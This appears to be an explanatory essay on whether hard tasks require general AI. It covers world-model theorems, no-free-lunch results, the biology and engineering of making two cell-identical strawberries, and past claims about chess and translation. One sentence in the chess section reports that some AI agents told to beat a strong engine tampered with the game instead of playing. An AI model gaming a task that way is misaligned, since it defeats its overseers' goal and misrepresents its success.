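| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most 8 |

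An optimal robot turns right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35. The exact match is partly luck, since the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38. With 200 tries instead of 20, that range would be about half a percentage point wide. More tries require longer sequences of subgoals, so the error falls as depth increases.

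A mediocre robot's choices reveal almost as much. If its failure rate is 0.5, it has to achieve only half the best possible chance of success. It can still do that if it chooses wrongly at 6 or 7, where the two chances are fairly close, but not at 5 or 8, where the worse option has less than half the chance of the better one. So the switch must come somewhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate falls between 0.30 and 0.40.

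Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate one would expect from the theorem.

### Random choices, hidden states and less general agents

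The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and can always see the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness makes the switch point less exact, because the observer sees only which option the robot is more likely to choose. With 20 tries, a probability of 0.35 and a failure rate of 0.2, a robot that doesn't randomise has to switch at exactly 7. One that does can favour either option at 6 and at 7, so its switch may come anywhere from 6 to 8. The failure rate must also be below one half, because at one half the robot could toss a coin at every offer and reveal nothing.

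The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This works because the goals have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the drawer and try it as often as it needs to. The robot reasons only at its first move, when it decides which way to bet. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

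Cifuentes's result about less general agents is easier to interpret. The 2025 proof uses goals with enormous numbers of alternatives, because "at most 7 openings in 20 tries" covers every order in which the openings could occur. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, the robot could be asked either to open the drawer once or to fail twice in a row. If each try has a 35% chance of success, the robot should prefer two failures (probability 0.42) to one opening, but one opening to three failures in a row (0.27). From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the chance of success is between 0.318 and 0.382. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

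An agent can therefore be much less general than the 2025 theorem assumes and still contain a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions in another way, by requiring good performance only on average over a range of tasks. But all these results use questions that test knowledge of particular probabilities, so it's less surprising that an agent that answers them correctly about every transition contains those probabilities.

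### One narrow goal

The 2025 theorem doesn't cover an agent that succeeds at just one goal. A player piano can perform a difficult sonata from a paper roll without any knowledge of music. Somebody had to know the piece to punch the roll, but the piano can play it without containing that knowledge.

Pursuing a single goal can require little information about the world. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that looks only at the current state is a list of 20 choices among 5 options, which can hold at most 46 bits of information. A full description of that world might need 1,900 separate probabilities, since each of the 100 pairs of state and action could lead to any of 20 states. An optimal policy for one goal can hold only a small part of that description. That part isn't always empty, since a LessWrong post on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment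 reports a result that holds for every reward except constant ones.

The strawberry task differs from the sonata because nobody could write out the steps in advance, as someone can by punching a piano roll. But this argument about tasks without a recipe depends on facts about biology and engineering that these theorems don't cover.

### The part of the environment that matters

Even when a theorem applies, the model need not cover everything. The causal model in the 2024 result covers only the variables that influence the utility. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise notes that a world model can leave out aspects of the environment that don't help with prediction or decision-making.

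In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test an agent on goals that isolate a single transition, and prove that good performance on those goals guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition. They also prove that behaviour alone can't guarantee accuracy where the agent performs badly. In one experiment, an agent planned its route through a maze of 625 positions using an incomplete model built from experience. When the researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal path. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the same agent often got stuck in loops.

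A strawberry-maker could similarly have an excellent model of plant tissue and a very poor one of human psychology. How broad its model has to be depends on how much of the world can affect the outcome, which varies with the details of the task and the laboratory. If suppliers, inspectors and rival users of the building can all stop the work, the model has to include them, but it can leave most of them out if people have already stocked and sealed the laboratory.

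Measurement can make the required model smaller still. A gardener with a moisture meter doesn't need to understand the weather to know when to water. Richens and Everitt also require their agent to withstand the loss of some of its inputs, such as the meter, whereas a real laboratory would replace a lost meter.

### Containing information and using it

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An outsider can extract the drawer's 35% from the robot's choices, but the robot might never represent that number explicitly. In principle, it could look up each answer in a gigantic table. The table would contain the same information but no process for finding a route or detecting a new obstacle.

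Gillen and Barnett's point about the computing resources needed to prepare every response in advance makes such a table implausible for a hard project. The theorems set no limit on those resources, so someone who wants to show that the strawberry task requires planning also needs this informal argument.

The same gap affects the risk claim. A system whose policy contains a good model of its laboratory has the information it would need to pursue some other goal there, but it could do so only if some part of it can take a new goal and search the model for a way to achieve it. A planner could do this, perhaps as soon as it was given a different objective, but the table could not.

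The theorems also don't require the agent to be one machine. They treat it as anything that receives goals and observations and produces actions. A collection of specialist services run by a human team fits this description, and if it performs well enough, the services and team together must contain a world model. This doesn't answer Drexler's objection, because the model might be spread over twenty programs and a dozen biologists, with none holding much of it.

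### Whether a long project counts as many goals

A defender of the capability claim might reply that a hard goal takes many steps. Making two matching strawberries would involve thousands of subgoals, from growing clean tissue to checking the finished fruit. Equipment would fail and cultures would die. If the AI succeeds despite these setbacks, perhaps it has met the theorems' assumptions after all.

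But the AI chooses the subgoals, whereas in the 2025 theorem someone else sets the goals and can ask about any transition. An AI running a project can pick a route through the parts of biology it understands and avoid the rest. Its success is good evidence that it knew the steps it took, particularly the ones that everything else depended on, but weak evidence that it knew anything about other routes.

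How much an AI must know about the steps on its own route depends on what happens if a step fails. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a single failure ruins it. The project succeeds 37% of the time with a method that works 99% of the time at each step, but only 0.6% of the time with one that works 95% of the time. An AI that can't tell these methods apart is likely to fail. But if it can repeat each step until it works, both methods eventually succeed, and it hardly needs to know the difference. The reply is therefore strongest for projects with irreversible steps, so it is stronger for copying an existing strawberry than for growing a matching pair.

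Changes of circumstance give the reply more support because they make the 2024 theorem relevant, and that theorem needs only one task. But the theorem requires success under every change to every relevant variable, while a real project involves a few dozen changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle a smaller set of changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less.

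However, people who commission a project usually want it to succeed whatever happens, and they don't know in advance whether the power will fail or a fungus will get into the greenhouse. If they want a 95% chance of success despite a thousand possible setbacks, the AI has to be ready for nearly all of the likely ones, even if only ten occur. An AI that people could rely on beforehand would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than one that succeeded once, perhaps because its circumstances were favorable.

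A strawberry-maker could learn on the job instead of knowing everything at the start. The agents in the 2024 theorem can't experiment after a change, but the strawberry-maker could stop work, investigate the fungus and continue a month later. It would then need to know less at the start but be able to learn more. This fits step 4 of the informal argument, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

So the reply does establish that a system that could reliably complete a long project with irreversible steps would need extensive knowledge of whatever could spoil the result, or a good way of getting that knowledge. The mathematics does not extend this conclusion to matters that could not affect the result.

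### The no-free-lunch theorem

However, people sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence is impossible, which would mean that no task could require it.

Four closed boxes each contain a coin showing heads or tails. A learner opens three and has to guess the coin in the fourth. If every arrangement of the four coins is equally likely, the first three give no information about the fourth, and every guessing strategy is right half the time. More generally, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

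Another version, in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), doesn't involve averaging. In it, a learner sees a sample of *m* items from a set of 2*m*, where 2*m* is more than four. For any learning method, there is some rule for labelling the items "yes" or "no" that gives the method at least a one-in-ten chance of getting at least a tenth of the labels wrong, even though a perfect rule exists.

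It follows that no system can be good at every conceivable problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that anyone who calls a learner general must have some range of problems in mind, whether or not they name it. Lu and colleagues prove a similar limit for suboptimal agents that look only at the current state. For any failure rate below 100%, such an agent will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. So "general" in the capability claim can't mean "able to do anything".

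A system can have general capability without doing well on every possible problem. Averaging over all possible problems gives equal weight to worlds where the past is no guide to the future. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations, and argues that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure and the learner prefers simple explanations. A system could be unable to predict random coin flips and still learn chemistry, accounting and Portuguese, as people do.

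The theorem also doesn't imply that a specialist must beat a general system at any particular job. A general system has to be bad at some problems, but they may be patternless ones that nobody will ever meet. In the setting of *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), a learner can be made broader without losing anything it could already learn. For every learning machine, there is another that can learn everything the first can and more, so there is no broadest learner.

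The important question about the strawberry task is how much structure its various problems share. Yudkowsky expects them to share a great deal, and Ngo expects less. The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with both views because it concerns the average over all possible worlds, while Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about the actual world.

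## What copying a strawberry cell by cell would take

Nobody has attempted the strawberry task, but researchers have done parts of it for other reasons. Their work gives a fair idea of where the difficulty lies and how much of it requires general reasoning.

The red flesh of a strawberry is the receptacle, the swollen base of the flower. The true fruits are the achenes, the hard specks on the surface that most people take for seeds. *Growth of the Strawberry Fruit Related to Flower Ovule Number*, an article from the University of California's agriculture division, gives a very rough figure of 200 ovules per berry. Each ovule that pollen fertilises becomes an achene containing an embryo, so a faithful copy of one strawberry would have to include about 200 plant embryos.

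### Counting the cells

Suppose a strawberry has a volume of 15 cubic centimetres and consists of round cells a tenth of a millimetre across. Dividing the strawberry's volume by that of one cell gives nearly 30 million cells. A machine that placed 1,000 cells a second would need about eight hours to build the fruit.

The true number of cells is smaller. For *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, Cheng and Breen (1992) used enzymes to separate the flesh of greenhouse strawberries into loose cells, then counted them.

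| Variety | Weight of ripe fruit | Cells in the flesh | Time to place them at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillikum | 3.8 g | 720,000 | 12 minutes |
| Tristar | 11.5 g | 1.96 million | 33 minutes |
| Selva | 15.6 g | 2.94 million | 49 minutes |

The largest fruit has only a tenth of the 30 million cells because ripe strawberry cells are big. Cheng and Breen put their average volume at about 6 million cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube 180 micrometres on a side.

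These counts leave out the achenes, whose cells are much smaller. If each achene takes up a cubic millimetre and has cells 20 micrometres across, 200 of them would add 25 million cells and another seven hours. Both sizes are guesses, but even if the resulting cell count is several times too low, the machine would finish within a couple of days. The imaginary machine is hard to build because it has to put the right living cell in the right place without killing it, not because there are so many cells. A machine that placed one cell a second would be nearly as hard to build.

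### Recording where everything is

Cheng and Breen had to take their strawberries apart to count the cells, which destroyed all information about where each cell was. Someone copying a particular fruit needs to know each cell's position, its type (skin, vein or storage tissue, for example) and something about its condition.

The amount of data would be manageable. The flesh of a large strawberry fills about 18 cubic centimetres, so a scan that sampled it every micrometre would record about 18 trillion points. At one byte each, they would fit on a large hard drive. A camera that recorded 100 million points a second would finish the scan in about two days.

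Getting light into the fruit is harder. The food writer Harold McGee explains that the cells inside a strawberry swell and pull apart as it ripens, which leaves the berry full of tiny air pockets. Light bends wherever air meets wet tissue, so a microscope can image only a shallow layer clearly. Biologists working with small plant organs slice them or soak them in chemicals that make the tissue transparent, and they have mapped every cell in organs such as ovules in three dimensions. But those organs have thousands of cells, not millions, and the treatment kills the cells. X-ray scanners can image the air pockets inside an intact fruit, but they can't easily distinguish between types of living cells.

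A cell's condition includes which genes are active, how much sugar it holds and whether it is about to divide. The usual ways of reading gene activity cell by cell destroy the cells, so with present methods the copier would lose the original and have to build two strawberries.

The copier might not need to record much about each cell's condition. The task lets the copy's molecules differ from the original's, and Cheng and Breen found that cell division in the flesh stops by the fifteenth day after the flower opens. A copy of a ripe strawberry only has to stay alive and firm for a while, and none of its flesh cells has to divide. An unripe strawberry would be much harder to copy because its cells still have to develop correctly.

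### Getting hold of the cells

Nobody can make a plant cell out of raw ingredients. Researchers have come closer with bacteria. *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a bacterium's genome and revived the cell with a synthetic one. The paper calls the result a living cell built from non-living parts, but the researchers replaced only the genome and relied on the dead cell's working machinery for reading genes and making proteins.

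A copier would do better to take living cells from strawberries. *Cell Lines from Strawberry Fruits* (Ric-Varas, 2020) describes cultures grown from leaves and from green, white and red fruit. If the cells all come from one plant, their genes match apart from occasional mutations, which meets one requirement with almost no extra work.

However, the cultures consist of callus, a lump of dividing cells without a fruit's organisation. The copier would have to turn callus cells into skin, veins and storage tissue in the right proportions. The cells would also need the right shapes, which depend partly on neighbouring cells pressing against them as they all grow. Keeping a stock of loose cells sorted by shape wouldn't solve this, because cells lose the shape they had in the tissue once they are separated from their neighbours.

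### Placing them and keeping them alive

Researchers can already print with living plant cells by suspending them in a gel and depositing the gel in a pattern. According to the review *Inkjet and Related Printing Technologies for Plant Systems*, they have printed fine, centimetre-scale structures with more than 80% of the cells surviving. They did this by growing the cells in liquid, so that most were single or in very small clumps, and choosing a nozzle wide enough for over 85% of the clumps to pass through.

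A cell survival rate of 80% is good for most purposes, but in a copy of the largest strawberry it would leave nearly 600,000 dead cells in the flesh. To reduce that to about three, the printer could kill no more than one cell in a million.

The review also distinguishes two kinds of printing that a copier would need to combine. Inkjet printing can handle single cells, while researchers build centimetre-sized objects mostly by extrusion, which squeezes out a thread of gel, or by volumetric printing, which sets a whole block at once. Most of a mature plant cell is a vacuole, a bag of watery fluid that the forces inside a nozzle can easily tear. A ripe strawberry cell is also far wider than the nozzle of an ordinary inkjet printer.

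So far, people have printed cells that suit printing. *Controlled delivery of phosphate to plants with optimized chemical and physical factors* describes finding the best printing pressure and needle size with a line of tobacco cells that are uniform and easy to grow in bulk. The researchers then stripped the walls from root cells of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists use as a standard test plant, printed the cells, and checked whether they survived and divided. They wanted to compare fertilisers, so the cells only had to live in the gel and respond to phosphate, not form a root.

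The printed cells would have to hold together as a fruit. McGee notes that a berry keeps its shape because the pressure inside each cell pushes it against its neighbours, and that the fruit softens when the cells lose water. The printed cells would need to seal any damage, regain their pressure, and stick firmly together in some places while leaving air gaps in others. The copier would also have to rebuild the fine channels that connect neighbouring cells through their walls and the veins that carry water through the flesh, or establish that the fruit can last an hour on a plate without them.

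Printing small young cells and letting them swell in place would avoid some of the damage. Strawberry cells grow about twelvefold in volume after the flower opens, so the young ones are less than half as wide as the ripe ones. But the copier would then have to make each of three million cells grow to a specified size and shape, which is much the same problem as growing a strawberry from the start.

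### What a computer can work out beforehand

A solver with enough computing power might try to skip most of the trial and error by simulating the tissue. The best guide to what that would involve is a simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute made by stripping a genome down to little more than its essential genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the bacterium's whole life cycle in three dimensions, including its metabolism, DNA copying, growth and division.

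Simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days, with one graphics processor handling the DNA and another handling everything else, according to *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026), the University of Illinois's account of the work. The simulated cycles came within two minutes of the real one on average. The simulation averaged out the motions of individual molecules rather than tracking every atom. It drew on years of measurements, and the team kept correcting it against experiments.

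*Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of a JCVI-syn3A cell that is 200 nanometres across, about half the usual width, and still contains 7,193 proteins. Roughly 180 million of these bacteria at full width would fit into one ripe strawberry cell. If simulation time grew in proportion to volume, simulating 105 minutes of one strawberry cell's life on the same two processors would take about three million years.

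That figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. Most of a strawberry cell is fluid that doesn't need to be simulated in detail, and a sensible engineer would simulate only the features that affect growth. Researchers are also training AI models to predict what cells do without simulating their chemistry. But every such shortcut requires someone to find out which details matter, usually by comparing predictions with real cells.

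### Growing two that match

A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum much used by people who work on AI alignment, has sketched a way to make two matching strawberries without building either of them cell by cell. His first step is to work out how to preserve the plate for a few decades and possibly for centuries, because the task names a particular plate. After that, the growers would:

1. obtain fertilised strawberry ovules that are genetically identical and physically very similar;
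2. learn to grow them into fruit in a controlled environment, preferably away from the parent plant;
3. cut the strawberry's genome down to the minimum that still deserves the name, and adapt it to conditions that hardly vary, such as darkness, weightlessness, a constant temperature and a supply of the growth hormone auxin from outside;
4. keep correcting this "programmable" strawberry until it grows the same way every time;
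5. grow two and put them on the plate.

He suggests making the cells unable to divide without a signal, perhaps a flash of light, which is one reason for growing the fruit in the dark. He guesses that a thousand people working mostly by hand, with computers and an advanced industrial economy behind them, would need about a hundred years. NASA usually puts the Apollo program's peak workforce at 400,000, so those 100,000 person-years equal about three months of Apollo's labour at its peak, although nobody could finish the project that quickly.

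The commenter's main claim is that the strawberry task is difficult in a different way from proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof probably requires an insight that nobody has had, while he thinks the strawberries require millions of small facts about the real world, each of which a competent researcher could find out. Another person in the discussion found this wild. He said that people seem extremely confused about how to make two identical strawberries, and that the simplest way might involve nanotechnology or something equally strange. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky probably had something like that in mind, but said that the task as stated doesn't require it.

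The first two steps of his plan need some correction. A fertilised ovule becomes an achene, which can grow into a plant but not into a berry. The berry's flesh comes from the mother plant, so the growers need two matching flowers, each with a receptacle and about 200 ovules. Two receptacles with the same genes are easy to get, because strawberry plants send out runners that root as clones. The embryos are harder to match, since each one normally inherits a different mix of genes. Crossing two thoroughly inbred parents, which the commenter mentions as a fallback, would make them match.

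Researchers studying ripening have grown tomato fruit away from the plant by culturing ovaries from flowers. The commenter cites this work but expects it to help only a little with strawberries. A tomato's flesh is the wall of its ovary, while a strawberry's is the receptacle, which needs signals from the achenes to grow. *Molecular mechanisms of plant hormones and sugars regulates strawberry fruit development* describes communication between the two as essential for both early growth and the fruit's final size. Auxin provides much of the signal, so supplying it from outside might replace the achenes' contribution. If so, the growers could perhaps leave out the achenes and their troublesome embryos, provided that whoever set the task accepts a strawberry without them.

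The third step also has a remote precedent. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* reports that the makers of JCVI-syn3A reduced a bacterial genome from 1,079,000 base pairs, the letters of DNA, to 543,000, leaving 493 genes. A garden strawberry has roughly 800 million base pairs and several versions of most genes. According to The Tech Interactive's *Do bigger genomes mean more editing opportunities?*, the gene-editing tool CRISPR can alter several copies at once, and scientists have already edited strawberries for traits such as firmness and sweetness. Changing a few traits is far less than stripping the genome to its essentials, particularly since the essentials of a fruit include everything that coordinates its cells, which has no counterpart in a bacterium.

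### Small differences that grow

The same sceptic also objected that growth is chaotic, meaning a tiny difference between two young fruits can become a large one later. Identical seeds and conditions therefore wouldn't be enough, and the growers would need controllers inside the fruit to adjust it as it grew.

The bacterial simulations support him. Thornburg and colleagues found that chance alone makes every simulated cell unique and makes daughter cells differ from each other. The strawberry task permits molecular differences between the two fruits, but these can lead to differences at the level of cells. For example, a cell with slightly more of some protein may divide an hour early and push its neighbour aside.

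Suppose each cell division in a growing strawberry has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a way that changes the final arrangement. A fruit with 2.94 million flesh cells needs about that many divisions, so it would contain three mistakes on average and have a 5% chance of containing none. A grower could raise a hundred fruits and expect about five perfect ones. If the chance of a mistake were one in a hundred thousand, the average would rise to 29 and only about one fruit in six trillion would be perfect, so growing many and discarding the failures would no longer be practical.

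The grower also has to find out which fruits are perfect. If inspecting every cell requires slicing or dissolving the fruit, nobody can identify two matching strawberries and then serve them. The grower doesn't have to measure an original, but still needs much of the same measuring technology, either to inspect the fruit or to understand the growing process well enough to trust it without inspection.

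The commenter accepted the need for constant correction. He proposed aiming light at precise points inside the fruit to control when cells divide, and using caged auxin, a form of the plant hormone that is inactive until light releases it. He thought the growers would have to correct the size, shape and orientation of cells as they watched them, perhaps working on parts of a cell at a time. He also expected them to discover why this plan fails and then find better plans.

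The controller wouldn't have to be very fast. Even if all 2.94 million divisions took place in the fifteen days after the flower opens, they would average about two a second. The real rate is lower because many of the cells exist before then. Cheng and Breen found that the varieties differ in size mainly because their flowers already have different numbers of receptacle cells when they open, so control would have to begin in the bud. The obstacle, again, is that light scatters in living tissue. Because of this, watching a cell a centimetre deep and aiming a beam at it are both unsolved problems, although a fruit bred to be clear, flat or very small would make both easier.

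### A worm that comes in matching pairs

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long that biologists have studied since the 1960s. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, not counting its eggs and sperm. John Sulston and his colleagues watched worms develop under a microscope and by 1983 had traced the ancestry of all these cells back to the fertilised egg. The pattern of divisions is almost the same in every worm. Hermaphrodites fertilise themselves, so laboratories can easily keep strains of nearly genetically identical worms.

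Anyone asked to put two of these worms on a plate, identical down to the cell, can pick two healthy adults out of a dish. This request is neither longer nor more ambitious than the one for strawberries, but it takes a few minutes instead of a century.

The worm has far fewer cells, and evolution has already done the work that the strawberry growers would have to do. If one division in a thousand went wrong, more than a third of worms would still come out perfect, but a strawberry would have nearly 3,000 mistakes. Strawberries also develop without a fixed cell-by-cell plan. Plant cells' roles generally depend on their position and surroundings, so two healthy berries can have different numbers of cells in different places.

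Two of the worms match in the number, type and ancestry of their cells, but their nerve cells aren't connected in exactly the same way, even when their genes are the same. Whether the worms are identical at the cellular level therefore depends on whether that level includes the connections between cells, which Yudkowsky's wording doesn't settle. One critic of the strawberry task complained that being identical at the cellular level isn't a scientifically grounded idea at all.

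A lenient judge might ask only that two strawberries have the same types of tissue in the same places, with roughly equal numbers of cells. Two well-grown clones might already come close to that. A stricter judge could require each cell to have a counterpart with the same neighbours, which is the standard used in the arithmetic above. If the judge also required each pair of cells to match in size to within 1%, selection would be useless and success would depend almost entirely on control. The capability claim is easy to refute under the lenient standard and quite plausible under the strictest one, so people may argue about the strawberry task for a long time because they have different standards in mind.

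### How much of the work needs general reasoning

The commenter's view doesn't contradict the second step of the argument for the capability claim, which says that every route passes through unsolved problems in several fields. His own plan has unsolved problems in genetics, plant physiology, microscopy and control engineering, and working in weightlessness would add problems in spaceflight. He denies only that any of them needs a great insight. His view is also consistent with the third step, that nobody can list the problems in advance, since he expects the work to overturn his plan.

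The commenter expects most of what the growers learned to apply only to the species, or even only to the particular genome. Knowing how one edited variety responds to a pulse of auxin on the ninth day, for example, wouldn't tell them much about a raspberry. One or more specialist systems could hold this knowledge, much as separate programs might handle image analysis, gene editing and the timing of the light.

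The tools would carry over better to other work. A microscope that could see every cell in a living strawberry would be a major advance in medicine, as would a printer that could assemble three million cells into a working organ. The sceptic suggested that anyone who could make the matching strawberries could probably mass-produce humans identical to the same degree with little more difficulty. That may be right for a team that learned to record and print arbitrary tissue, but it is much less likely for one that bred a strawberry that develops unusually predictably. The two versions of the task therefore differ in how much dangerous ability a team would gain, as well as in how hard they are.

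The need for general reasoning is clearest when deciding what to try next. A project leader would have to choose whether to print ripe cells or young ones, whether to keep the achenes, and when to stop funding a promising method. Each choice requires knowledge from several fields. An expert on nozzles might favor printing young cells, for instance, while an expert on growth might advise against it.

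Like Gillen and Barnett, the sceptic thinks people could not make such decisions well or quickly enough for an AI that did the rest of the work. He adds that if dividing the project into small jobs is easy, an AI that can do those jobs can probably divide the project too. If dividing it is hard, people will do it slowly, and the project will take a long time.

The commenter replied that people and AI systems fail in different ways. He imagines an AI that can do nearly everything needed to work alone for two weeks but sometimes gets stuck and fails to detect it, especially when a newly invented tool produces images unlike anything in its training. A person looking at the same images might spot the problem immediately. In his view, people would stay useful because they notice different things, even if the AI is better at most of the work. The sceptic's dilemma doesn't quite cover this case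 because it treats jobs as differing only in how long they take.

Neither of them has evidence from a project of this size. But the breadth the work requires is across laboratory science. Nothing in the stages above calls for skill at deceiving or persuading people, unless the solver has to hire a thousand researchers and keep them funded for a century. An AI in a well-stocked laboratory wouldn't have to do that. The engineering therefore supports a weaker form of the capability claim, that whoever leads the project must learn and plan across many technical fields. It gives little support to the stronger form, that the same leader must also be good at everything else.

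### Whether any solver would need experiments

A very intelligent system might need fewer experiments than people do, or perhaps none. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an essay about a different technology, argues that it would still need them. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it in isolation. Nobody has done this for the parts of a new kind of tiny machine. Simulation can't replace that work, for the reason Barnett gave about fusion rockets, so researchers have to build things and see how they fail.

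One respondent to the essay argued that the same reasoning would have failed badly in 2008, when people claimed that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a protein folds. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later did so for a great many proteins, though it is nothing like a superintelligence. The respondent added that design is easier than prediction, because a designer can choose proteins whose folding is especially predictable. Others answered that AlphaFold still makes errors, which would multiply in a design with many untested parts.

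AlphaFold is evidence for both sides, because it spared biologists a lot of experiments but relied on the many protein structures they had already measured. Nobody has a similar dataset on how each cell in a strawberry responds to heat, light and hormones. A solver could learn more from the existing data than people have, but it couldn't get the missing measurements from that data.

Choosing a predictable case can help with growing two matching strawberries, but not with copying a given one. Long before engineers could calculate the stresses in a bridge, they built sound ones by making the parts stronger than necessary. Growers with gaps in their knowledge could likewise choose a strawberry that develops predictably.

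So any solver would probably need experiments for either version, but intelligence could greatly reduce their number. It can do less to shorten each one. A strawberry takes about thirty days to go from open flower to ripe fruit. A hundred rounds of trials, each depending on the results of the last, would take the growers about eight years, even if they ran ten thousand fruits in parallel and understood every result instantly. They could halve that by stopping most trials at fifteen days, when the cells have finished dividing, and a better thinker would find more ways like this to save time. A solver that needed only five rounds could finish in five months, once it had the equipment.

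## Tasks once said to need general intelligence, and what performed them

Nobody has produced a pair of matching strawberries, so nobody can test the capability claim on its most famous example. But people have made much the same claim about other tasks, and machines have since performed several of them. That record gives some idea of how far to trust the intuition that a task needs a general system.

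### The label "AI-complete"

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a label for a family of mathematical problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the rest. Erik Mueller used the term in his 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, where he wrote that solving any one AI problem would solve the others.

The term "AI-complete" usually has a looser meaning. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies it to problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, and adds that such a problem is "just too hard". Its examples are seeing and using language as well as a person does. According to the 2003 edition, both may look separable from the rest of intelligence, but every attempt had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to require. LessWrong's *AI-complete* lists machine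 translation for the same reason, and notes that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem is.

Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, has proposed a formal definition that keeps the original analogy. A problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and if an efficient procedure can turn every other AI problem into it. Holding a conversation might qualify, because an examiner can include any other problem in it, such as a chess position to analyse. The strawberry task fails both conditions, because nobody can do it yet and an examiner couldn't pose a chess problem to a machine that only made strawberries.

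The strawberry task could be AI-complete only in the Jargon File's sense. The capability claim requires that sense, but applying it depends on someone's judgement that no simpler route exists.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, suggested that anyone who built a successful one would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that played only chess would ever beat everybody. He thought a program that could beat everybody would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

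Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

Hofstadter seems to have reasoned from how people play. Strong human players can't examine millions of positions, so they rely on judgement and imagination that also serve them elsewhere. A computer didn't have to play this way. The rules of chess specify exactly what each move does and how a game is won, so a program can simulate lines of play and determine their results. The argument for the capability claim therefore fails at step 2, because a chess program doesn't have to solve problems in several fields.

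Specialized chess engines still play far better than general language models when each plays unaided. The best engine, Stockfish, is rated about 3,600 on computer-chess testers' lists. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, though the two scales don't match exactly. In August 2025, Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok 4's at about 800, the level of casual players. Kimi K2 was eliminated in the first round after repeatedly proposing illegal moves.

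Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game. For a gap of 2,400 rating points, that is about one point in a million games. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, and general models have improved a great deal since that tournament, but they started very far behind.

A general model with access to a computer can download Stockfish and play the moves it recommends, although some agents told to beat a strong engine have tampered with the game instead. The model's own weakness at chess hardly matters if it knows when to use an engine.

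### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, argued in 1960 that computers would not produce high-quality translations without human help. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. An English reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen and not a writing pen. The grammar allows either, so the reader must be relying on knowledge of how big boxes and pens usually are.

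Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the computer an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. Step 3 of the argument for the capability claim is similar: nobody can list in advance the problems a solver will meet.

Bar-Hillel was right that nobody could list all the facts a translation program might need, and programs with hand-written rules went on translating badly for decades. Later systems did not need such a list because they learned from existing translations. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began estimating translations statistically from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. In 2016, Google began switching its translation service to neural networks trained on enormous numbers of translated sentences. These specialist systems picked up some knowledge of the world while learning to translate,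 but could use it only to translate. They often failed on sentences like Bar-Hillel's but handled ordinary text well enough for a great many people to rely on them.

General language models have since caught up with the specialist systems and mostly passed them. Most easily recognize that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", but this proves little because linguists have discussed the sentence in print for sixty years and the models were trained on those discussions.

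Better evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) covered 30 language pairs, about half of which were judged by professional annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, was among the best systems for most of the pairs that people judged. Automatic scoring instead favoured Hunyuan-MT, a model with only 7 billion parameters that Tencent had trained for translation. Tencent reported that it came first in 30 of 31 pairs. The organisers had warned that automatic scores may favour systems that use similar scores to choose among their own candidate translations.

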